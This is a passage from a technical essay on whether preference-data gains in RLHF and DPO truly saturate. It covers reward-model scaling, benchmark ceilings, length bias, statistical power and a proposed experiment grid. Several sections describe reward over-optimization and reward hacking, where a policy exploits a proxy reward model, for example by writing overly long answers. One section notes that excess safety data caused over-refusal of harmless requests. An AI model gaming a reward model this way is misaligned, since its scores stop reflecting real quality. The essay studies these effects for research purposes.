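This curve has a broad peak. The policy has 85% of the maximum gain at half the distance to the peak and 89% at one and a half times that distance, so a few noisy evaluations in this range would look like a plateau. At about 2.7 times the distance, the policy has lost the entire gain.

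Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of updates, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. A plot of quality against updates would therefore have much the same shape as the formula's curve. If every update used new prompts, a plot of quality against the number of prompts would have the same broad peak, which would look like saturation in prompts. But more prompts wouldn't remove the peak, because they don't correct the proxy.

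A better proxy would raise the peak and move it to a greater distance. Gao and colleagues found that $a$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. The peak is very sensitive to $b$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 1/3$, it comes at a distance of about 7.4 and a score of 2.5. Lowering $b$ to $1/4$ moves it to a distance of about 20 and a score of 5.

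Adding a KL penalty did not have the same benefit. It made the gold score level off sooner, but policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the penalty. In this respect, the penalty worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

New comparisons can also help if they cover the responses that the policy now writes. Suppose developers divide the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

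$$k \cdot R(d/k) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With two rounds, a policy that moves as far as the old peak gains 1.69 times as much as before. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it rests on strong assumptions. Still, it suggests that a few thousand comparisons of the current policy's responses might be more useful than the same number of comparisons of older responses.

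The sign of over-optimization is that the training reward and KL divergence keep rising while an independent measure of quality flattens or falls. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO results fit this pattern, since quality peaked early while KL divergence kept growing.

### When the reward model needs more comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. More comparisons led to a better policy and less over-optimization, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A researcher who had tested only 500 and 1,000 comparisons might have wrongly concluded that more data made no difference.

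A control experiment, described in a footnote, tested whether the smallest datasets gave the proxy too few updates. Training for four epochs instead of one did not change the gold score, but training for one epoch on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Both runs made the same number of updates, so the improvement came from the new comparisons.

This is the comparison between runs (c) and (d) in the four-run example, applied to reward models, so the earlier statement that nobody appears to have published such an experiment is true only of DPO. The result also counts against the guess that a few passes over a small set of preference pairs would do nearly as well as one pass over a larger set. Inconsistent labels can't explain why repetition failed, because the gold model scored responses consistently. However, the control was meant to explain the threshold near 2,000 comparisons,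 and repetition may work better for a reward model already trained on tens of thousands.

With human judgements, accuracy also keeps rising well beyond that threshold. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on about 140,000 comparisons of chatbot responses. Each doubling of the number of comparisons seen raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about the same amount.

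A curve of this kind can look like early saturation when plotted on a linear horizontal axis. Going from 1,000 to 128,000 comparisons takes seven doublings, and the first four are complete by 16,000. By then the reward model has made 57% of its total gain on an eighth of the data, but the last doubling still adds as much as the first. The last doubling needs 64,000 new comparisons, compared with 1,000 for the first, so whether it is worth paying for depends on the price of comparisons.

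Bai and colleagues took this curve from checkpoints of a single epoch at a constant learning rate, so the numbers of comparisons and updates rise together. The control by Gao and colleagues suggests that the comparisons matter more, although it used much smaller models and datasets.

Reward models were also less accurate when both responses had high scores. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, and the training data contains fewer of them. Bai and colleagues therefore expected reinforcement learning to bring smaller gains as the policy improved. If the shortage of good responses is the main problem, the policy stops improving because there is too little preference data of the right kind.

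The share of a dataset that a reward model needs varies widely. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of several sizes on four public datasets. Accuracy on similar held-out pairs reached 95% of its final value with 10% to 25% of Anthropic's dataset, depending on the model, but took at least half of SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

Treating a model as saturated once it reaches 95% of its final accuracy makes saturation look earlier than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the final accuracy is 70%, 95% of it is 66.5%, which is only about 83% of the improvement over guessing. The paper doesn't give the number of epochs or the learning-rate schedule, so it is also unclear how much extra training came with the extra pairs.

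Two later studies used far more data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, made 15 million preference pairs from votes on answers at StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one epoch and tested them as they went. The results depended on the type of test:

- On adversarial tests, which contain well-written responses with deliberate flaws, models of all three sizes kept improving.
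- On tests with objectively correct answers, the largest model improved throughout, the middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve on any.
- On subjective tests of what people or AI judges prefer, none of the models showed a clear improvement with more data.

The batch size was 10,000 pairs, so the whole run had about 1,500 updates, and again pairs and updates increased together. But each model's training history was the same for every test, so neither can explain why a model levelled off on one test and kept improving on another. The largest model's training loss also fell suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, or 1,260 updates. A curve that stopped at 10 million pairs would not have included this drop, though it happened only once and may have been peculiar to that run.

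*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that label quality can cause a plateau. The team trained reward models on growing numbers of public preference pairs, with and without checking the labels. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their small, carefully checked starting set did not produce a better model. When they removed or corrected doubtful pairs, the reward model kept improving as the dataset grew.

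The early experiments used one epoch, so in both curves the number of updates increases with the amount of data. But the unchecked data gave the model at least as many updates as the filtered data, so the number of updates can't explain why only the filtered data helped. Someone who saw only the unchecked curve might have concluded that reward models had learned all they could from preference pairs.

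How annotators checked the labels also mattered. Adding pairs they had judged from the conversation alone raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding pairs they had judged with access to search engines, other AI tools and detailed guidelines raised it from 71.0 to 74.2. The three groups of annotated pairs were different, but the researchers checked before annotation that the groups gave results within 0.6 points of each other.

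In the same study, a reward model with eight billion parameters overtook the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion, after training on only 1.8% of a 16-million-pair dataset. This doesn't establish that the model saturated early, because it could have kept improving after overtaking the earlier one. Even 1.8% of the dataset is about 290,000 pairs, twice the size of the dataset used by Bai and colleagues.

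Liu and colleagues also increased the batch size from 256 to 10,240 for their final runs and switched from a linear schedule to a constant learning rate. Training on the same pairs then took one-fortieth as many updates, and final performance did not change. This suggests that, within limits, the number of updates may matter less for reward models than the data. But several settings changed together, so this isn't a clean test of the number of updates.

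To test whether the reward model limits a policy, a developer can replace that model with one trained on more or better comparisons and leave the policy's prompts, updates and schedule unchanged. If the policy then improves further, the earlier plateau was due to a lack of good preference data. People usually conclude nearly the opposite when a policy stops improving early.

### When the test cannot register an improvement

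A model that already passes almost every item on a test has little room to raise its score. After fine-tuning on each of three datasets, the seven-billion-parameter WorldPM model scored at least 98.5% on a test of whether reward models favour refusing dangerous requests. So did the same model without WorldPM training. The models could differ considerably on harder requests without the test showing it.

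High benchmark scores can also become much less informative before they get close to 100%. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. Models that scored over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on the other benchmarks than models that scored about 80. One of their own models, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 90.3 on RewardBench, while an earlier 70-billion-parameter model scored 95.1. But the smaller model had the higher average across all seven benchmarks, 75.2 compared with 73.8.

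Shen and colleagues saw a similar difference as they added data. Accuracy rose on pairs like those in the training data, but scores on most parts of RewardBench stayed the same, and some fell. Those scores don't show that the reward models had stopped learning, because the extra pairs may have had little to do with the benchmark's tasks.

Errors in the test's own labels make improvements look smaller. If a share $e$ of the labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, a model with true accuracy $p$ will appear to have accuracy

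$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80% against them, and an improvement in true accuracy from 90% to 95% shows up as one from 74% to 77%. People often disagree about which response is better. Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled the data for Bai and colleagues only about 63% of the time.

Accuracy can stay high when a reward model has seriously deteriorated. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels, most of their reward models kept around 90% or more of their peak accuracy. But the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, so the models still usually picked the right response, with much less confidence. A test that counts only correct choices would miss most of this loss of confidence, and presumably a gain as well.

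Safety tests are especially prone to ceilings because a well-behaved model may pass every one. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that adding a few hundred safety demonstrations (about 3% of the total) to ordinary instruction data made LLaMA models much safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. The study used supervised fine-tuning, but when a few hundred preference pairs seem to be enough, one can also ask whether the model has stopped improving or has only reached the test's ceiling.

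Suppose a model gives no harmful response to any of 300 test prompts. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest failure rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\log 0.05$ is about $-3$, so $p$ is about $3/300$, or 1%. This is an example of what statisticians call the rule of three, which says that after $n$ trials with no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore compatible with one harmful response in every hundred dangerous requests. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests would give 10,000 harmful responses.

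The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell whether more safety data would help. Suppose training on 300 safety examples brings the failure rate down to 1% and training on 3,000 brings it down to 0.1%. On a test of 300 prompts, the first model would fail three times on average and the second 0.3 times. But there is a 5% chance that the first model doesn't fail at all, in which case the test can't show that the second is better, even though its failure rate is ten times lower. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 1% to 0.5%, would take about 4,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

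Even a much larger test covers only the kinds of request its designers thought of. A few hundred examples might teach a model to refuse obvious requests for help with a crime, but not the same requests in disguise. Shen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that safety needs unusually little data. Of their four datasets, SafeRLHF took the largest share of its pairs to reach 95% of its final accuracy.

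### When the judge favours long answers

People and AI judges often prefer longer responses, and models can pick up this preference quickly. Early in WorldPM's training, the model correctly judged 82% of the validation pairs in which people had preferred the longer response, but only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The model seems to have learned to favor longer responses almost immediately, then spent most of its training learning the exceptions.

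A test in which the better response is usually the longer one would detect the first kind of learning but miss much of the second. To see how this affects a chatbot, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 256 responses to each prompt and used different checkpoints of WorldPM to choose the best one. The largest WorldPM model made its best choices on AlpacaEval after only 0.6 million training pairs, but its choices on Arena Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, kept improving until 10 million.

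The responses that WorldPM chose became shorter as its training continued. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, while AlpacaEval's is instructed only to judge which answer people would prefer, and AlpacaEval's raw scores rose and fell with length. The apparent saturation point for the same checkpoints differed by a factor of about 17 between the two benchmarks, probably in large part because of what the judges preferred. Olmo 3's best dataset size also depended on the test, although those tests measured different abilities.

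But length doesn't explain every flat curve on subjective tests. The researchers fitted a model that separated the influence of length and formatting from that of WorldPM's scores. This made the largest model's advantage over the middle one clearer, but more training data still brought no improvement. On HelpSteer2, where trained annotators had followed detailed guidelines, the correction hardly changed the results. StackExchange voters may value different qualities than these annotators did, and more votes wouldn't resolve that difference.

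The extra training still helped, although the subjective tests didn't show it directly. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 human comparisons gave a style-corrected Arena Hard score of 65.1. Starting from the WorldPM model instead raised the score to 70.2. WorldPM had also received about 1,500 more updates, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the extra pairs.

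Length bias can also have the opposite effect and hide over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes excessive length as a way for a policy to exploit a reward model that has learned to associate long answers with good ones. If the judge has the same bias, its scores may keep rising while the answers get worse. A developer who compares answers of similar length might then find that quality levelled off much earlier than it appears to from the raw scores. Correcting for length can therefore move an apparent saturation point in either direction.

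## How should a claim of early saturation be tested?

A fair test has to vary the number of distinct preference pairs and the number of training updates separately, and include enough test prompts to detect a modest gain. The experiment proposed below uses DPO, public data and runs of ordinary length.

### A grid of pairs and updates

The proposal is to train the same SFT model on 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 distinct pairs, for 125, 500 or 2,000 updates, at a batch size of 128. The number of epochs follows from the other two:

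| Distinct pairs | 125 updates (16,000 presentations) | 500 updates (64,000 presentations) | 2,000 updates (256,000 presentations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | 64 epochs |
| 16,000 | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs |
| 64,000 | 0.25 epochs | 1 epoch | 4 epochs |

Only eight of the nine cells are distinct, because a quarter of an epoch on 64,000 pairs trains the policy on 16,000 pairs once each, as does one epoch on 16,000 pairs.

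The longest runs are about as long as the 260,000-pair run for the seven-billion-parameter Instruct model in *Olmo 3*. UltraFeedback is slightly too small, with 61,054 training pairs by Kruzhilov's count, but Dolci-Instruct-DPO has about 259,000. The sets should have one pair per prompt, and each smaller set should be part of the next larger one, as in the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues. Each new random seed should draw new sets, because a single draw of 4,000 pairs might be unusually good or bad.

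Early saturation shouldn't be tested on a tiny model, because the result might depend on the choice of judge. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models rank the same nine DPO settings by chat quality. The rankings nearly agreed for policies with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), but the correlation was −0.27 for a policy with 0.6 billion.

### Tuning and cost

Every run warms up over its first 10% and then decays linearly to zero. The summed learning rate is therefore half the number of updates times the peak. Each cell gets its own search over three peak rates:

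| Updates | Peak learning rates to try |
|---|---|
| 125 | 0.000008, 0.000016, 0.000032 |
| 500 | 0.000002, 0.000004, 0.000008 |
| 2,000 | 0.0000005, 0.000001, 0.000002 |

These give summed learning rates of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 at every length, so a researcher can also compare runs that have the same summed rate but different numbers of updates. The middle values for 500 and 2,000 updates are the best rates that Mahadik and colleagues found for their two largest models in runs of similar length, and the middle value for 125 is an extrapolation. These rates are only a starting point, so if the best rate in a cell is the highest or lowest of the three, the search should go further in that direction. $\beta$ stays fixed, but the early peak in the runs of Rafailov and colleagues depended on $\beta$, so the corner cells are worth repeating with a second value.

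The researcher should decide in advance what "best" means. Mahadik and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model did best on chat tests with a peak learning rate of 0.0000004, but did best on fixed-answer benchmarks with a rate five times as high, 0.000002. Validation loss is a poor substitute for either. On a scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst, the setting with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on chat tests.

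The final comparison should also use different prompts from those used to choose the rate, as in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The best of three equally good runs scores, by luck, an average of 0.85 standard errors above their true quality, and reusing the prompts would carry that error into the comparison.

Three learning rates and two further seeds at the best rate make five runs per cell, or 40 runs in all. The total number of updates is

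$$5 \times (2 \times 125 + 3 \times 500 + 3 \times 2{,}000) = 38{,}750$$

That is about 19 times the length of the Olmo 3 Instruct run. A researcher could save about a fifth by dropping the two weaker learning rates after 600 updates in the longest runs. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings at that point correlated with the final rankings at 0.63 to 0.90. The risk is that a high learning rate leads early but over-optimizes later.

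### Adding prompt diversity and checkpoints

The grid can't show whether new pairs help because they bring new prompts. A diversity arm would test this by holding the size at 16,000 pairs and comparing the grid's 16,000 varied prompts with two new conditions. One would use 1,600 prompts with ten pairs each, and the other 16,000 prompts on a single subject, such as programming. All responses should come from the same source models, and the same judge should rank them. The prompts should be new to the policy. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* suggests that, in its sonnet experiment, pairs built from the SFT sonnets mainly reinforced what the model had already learned.

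Each condition needs runs of both 125 and 500 updates, because Im and Li's theory predicts that a policy takes longer to learn from varied data. Five runs of each length in each condition add 6,250 updates.

A checkpoint arm needs no extra training. Every run of 500 updates saves its weights after 125, and every run of 2,000 saves them after 500. If the examples come in the same order, each checkpoint has seen the same pairs the same number of times as a finished run of that shorter length. The searches at each two neighbouring lengths share one peak learning rate, either 0.000008 or 0.000002 depending on the lengths, and at that rate the checkpoint and the finished run differ only in their schedules. The checkpoint's learning rate is still 83% of its peak, and its learning rate summed over all updates so far is 1.5 times that of the finished run.

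The result would apply only to this schedule. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO runs that warm up for 5% of the updates, hold the peak learning rate for 20% and decay over the rest. A checkpoint a quarter of the way through such a run has received 47% of the run's summed learning rate, compared with 37.5% under the linear schedule proposed here. The decay also begins at that checkpoint, which would make it a convenient place to start a cooldown branch.

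### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation for a plateau | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A few thousand distinct pairs are enough | At 500 and at 2,000 updates, 4,000 pairs do as well as 64,000 |
| A few updates are enough | For 4,000 and 16,000 pairs, 125 updates do as well as 2,000 |
| The policy over-optimizes | Quality falls in the longer runs while KL divergence keeps growing, and a lower learning rate delays the fall |
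| Small sets wear out | The number of pairs matters little in short runs and a lot in long ones |
| New prompts matter more than new pairs | 1,600 prompts with ten pairs each do worse than 16,000 with one |
| The schedule creates the plateau | Checkpoint scores level off while finished runs of the same lengths keep improving |

Several of these patterns can be true together. Tan and colleagues found something like the first in reinforcement learning, up to 25 repetitions. If preference pairs lost value with repetition at the same rate as pretraining text does in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, four passes over 4,000 pairs would be worth about 14,900 fresh pairs, and 64 passes about 63,000. Sets of 4,000 and 16,000 pairs would then be almost equally good at 125 updates, and the difference between 4,000 and 64,000 pairs would appear mainly at 2,000 updates.

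When the benefit of extra pairs depends on the number of updates, statisticians call it an interaction. These invented win rates contain a large one:

| Distinct pairs | 125 updates | 500 updates | 2,000 updates | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 55 | 57 | 49 | 57 |
| 16,000 | 56 | 59 | 58 | 59 |
| 64,000 | 56 (same cell as above) | 60 | 63 | 63 |

Going from 4,000 to 64,000 pairs adds 3 points at 500 updates and 14 at 2,000. The interaction is the difference, 11 points. Neither the 14 nor the 11 shows what the extra pairs are worth to a developer, since nobody would choose to train for 2,000 updates on 4,000 pairs after seeing that it scores 49. A developer who can choose the length of training should compare the best scores for each dataset size, which differ by 6 points. For a developer limited to 125 updates, going from 4,000 to 16,000 pairs adds one point.

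A negative interaction, in which extra pairs help less in longer runs, could mean that repetition narrows the small set's gap with the larger one. It could also result from measuring performance as a win rate. Raising the odds of winning by half increases a 50% win rate to 60%, but a 90% win rate only to about 93%. A test should therefore check whether the interaction remains after converting win rates to log-odds. If the order of two datasets reverses as training gets longer, no conversion that preserves the order of win rates can remove the interaction.

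### Reporting the runs, and why equal KL asks something else

For every point on its curve, a saturation study should report the number of distinct pairs and prompts, the number of presentations and updates, the summed and final learning rates, and the KL divergence. It should also state whether the KL divergence is per token or per response, and which prompts it was measured on. Readers can then work out most of what changed along with the data.

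*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) says that alignment methods are customarily compared by their win rates at a given KL divergence. This comparison shows which data gives the most improvement for a given movement away from the reference model, while a comparison at equal updates shows what a given amount of training achieves. The answers can differ because KL divergence is a result of training. Suppose 64,000 pairs produce a better policy than 4,000 partly because the policy can safely move further. A comparison at equal KL removes that part of the benefit, even though the developer does end up with a better model.

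Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a formula that makes the difference concrete. In their simplified model, the average improvement in true reward is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of reward among responses, and $p$ the chance that a response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are possible answers to a given prompt. For large $m$, the best of $m$ normally distributed rewards is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean, so each extra comparison helps less. A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can improve by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

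With $p = 0.01$, the data term is 4.4 for 4,000 comparisons and 7.2 for 64,000. If $K$ is 4, both datasets have the same limit of 2.8 standard deviations, so the extra 60,000 comparisons look useless. If $K$ is 10, the limits are 3.0 and 3.8. Testing the two datasets at the same small KL divergence can therefore show data saturation that disappears with a larger KL budget. These are upper limits in an idealised model, so they don't predict how much DPO would gain.

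Each cell of the proposed grid has three learning rates, which should give three KL divergences. The researcher can then plot quality against both KL and updates for each dataset.

### How large a gain would the test notice?

The standard error of a win rate $w$ on $n$ independent prompts is $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. Near 50% this is about 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 5.6 points on MT-Bench's 80. If two policies are analysed as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.5 and 7.9 points. A difference has to be at least 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, which is 7 points on AlpacaEval and 22 on MT-Bench.

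Suppose each doubling of the data adds one point, so going from 16,000 to 64,000 pairs adds two. A test on 805 prompts would find this gain significant about one time in eight, and a test on 80 prompts would find it significant barely more often than if there were no gain. Many published plateaus, including the levelling-off in Bernardelle and Demartini's experiment, could therefore be continued improvement at this rate.

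Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models on each question. Some prompts are hard for every policy, and comparing policies on the same prompts removes that variation. If exactly one of the two policies beats the baseline on 20% of prompts, this pairing reduces the standard error of the difference on 805 prompts from 2.5 to 1.6 points. Detecting a two-point gain 80% of the time would still take about 3,900 prompts.

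Averaging several responses per prompt also reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples, averaging four answers to each question halves the variance. Wang (2025) finds in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the randomness in models' answers usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, using both pairing and averaging reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

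Wang also explains that a smooth training curve can be misleading because every checkpoint answers the same questions. The fluctuations in the curve therefore show only the noise in the answers, and a different set of questions could shift the whole curve or change its slope.

Verdicts on related questions are not independent either. Miller found that the standard error on one reading-comprehension test tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. The two turns of an MT-Bench conversation are also related, so 160 verdicts are not 160 independent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Its method includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. If the test shows a difference, the pipeline's error bars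 are probably too narrow.

Adding more prompts does not reduce the noise from training. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two cells with three seeds each has a standard error of 1.6 points, even with unlimited prompts. Three seeds are too few to estimate that variation in one cell, but if the variation is similar in all eight cells, the researcher can pool their estimates.

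*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated-measures analysis and mixed-effects models, which extend the paired comparison to many models on the same questions and could handle all eight cells at once. Eight cells give 28 pairwise comparisons, so if the cells did not differ, about 1.4 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The researcher should name a few main comparisons beforehand or apply a correction to all 28, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

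### Failing to find a difference is not showing equality

A non-significant difference can't establish saturation, because a small test can fail to detect a real gain. The researcher has to choose a margin $m$, the largest gain that would not justify collecting more data, and show that the true gain is smaller than $m$.

The standard method is an equivalence test. It runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is below $m$ and the other for whether it is above $-m$. Both pass at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies this to claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, and gives the number of questions as

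$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $p_d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models succeeds. Singh presents this as the requirement for an 80% chance of passing when the models are truly equal. In fact it gives 80% for each one-sided test and only about 60% for passing both. For a saturation claim that matters little, since the question is whether the larger dataset is better by more than $m$, which takes only one of the tests. With $p_d$ at 20%, the formula gives:

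| Largest gain to rule out | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 500 |
| 3 points | about 1,400 |
| 2 points | about 3,100 |
| 1 point | about 12,400 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. At the same rate of disagreement, AlpacaEval can rule out a gain of about 4 points, and MT-Bench a gain of about 12. These figures don't account for variation between seeds, and the test needs even more prompts if the larger dataset is slightly better.

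Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or with answers to the individual questions on the relevant tasks. Similar scores can conceal many changed answers. Two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 17.7% of the answers were right in one version and wrong in the other. Saturation studies should release the judge's verdict on every prompt so that others can run the paired test with a margin they choose.

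### Choosing a curve

Researchers could fit several curves besides Khera and colleagues' exponential. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared functions for predicting how classifiers improve with more labelled examples. Among the one-parameter functions, the Hill function $D/(D+D_0)$ fitted best in nine of ten settings, and the exponential fitted best in the other.

The choice of curve strongly affects where saturation seems to begin. If an exponential and a Hill function both complete half of their rise at 10,000 pairs, the exponential completes 90% by about 33,000 pairs, while the Hill function takes until 90,000.

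With few points, a good fit says little. Suppose the win rates at 2,000 updates are 54, 58 and 60 for 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 pairs. Four familiar curves all come within 0.7 points of every score:

| Curve | Predicted win rate at 256,000 pairs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with a ceiling | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Hill function, with a fitted starting score | 60.6 | 60.9 |
| Power law with a ceiling | 61.0 | 62.0 |
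| Straight line in the logarithm of the data | 63.3 | none |

The first three curves have three parameters each, so they pass exactly through the three points, and only a larger run can distinguish them. One epoch on 256,000 Dolci pairs takes 2,000 updates, the same as the longest column of the grid. With the same tuning and seeds, this adds 10,000 updates in total. The researcher should publish each curve's prediction before training. A careful evaluation might distinguish 60 from 63.3, but probably not 60.0 from 60.6. If it can't distinguish the predictions, the researcher should conclude that the ceiling is unknown.

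Research on larger scaling experiments supports this caution. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed two curves of the same form whose errors were both within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend considering the full range of near-best fits. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) fitted a saturating curve to short toy-system runs that had not yet levelled off, and the data couldn't determine the saturation parameter.

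Held-out points are already standard elsewhere. Every plot in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) includes some to test extrapolation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half followed the prediction closely. In the same paper, computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 on the same training problems, so a ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the dataset.

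Aouad and colleagues tested their formula by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. Neither of the first two curves has a ceiling. But each run made one pass through its data with 600 comparisons per update, so the number of updates rose from 1 to 500 as the dataset grew. The number of prompts also rose, from 2 to 1,000. The fit therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the comparisons.

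### A checklist for published curves

- What does the horizontal axis count, and what else increases along it?
- Are the points checkpoints from one run or finished runs? If they are checkpoints, what was the learning rate doing?
- Did warmup scale with the length of the run, and did the researchers retune the learning rate?
- Did any run repeat the small dataset for as many updates as the large one received?
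- Did the larger datasets also cover more kinds of prompt?
- Did KL divergence keep growing after quality levelled off?
- How many test prompts and training seeds are there, and how large a gain could they have missed?
- Did the researchers say in advance how small a gain would count as none?
- Does the fitted curve have a ceiling built in, and did it predict a larger run correctly?
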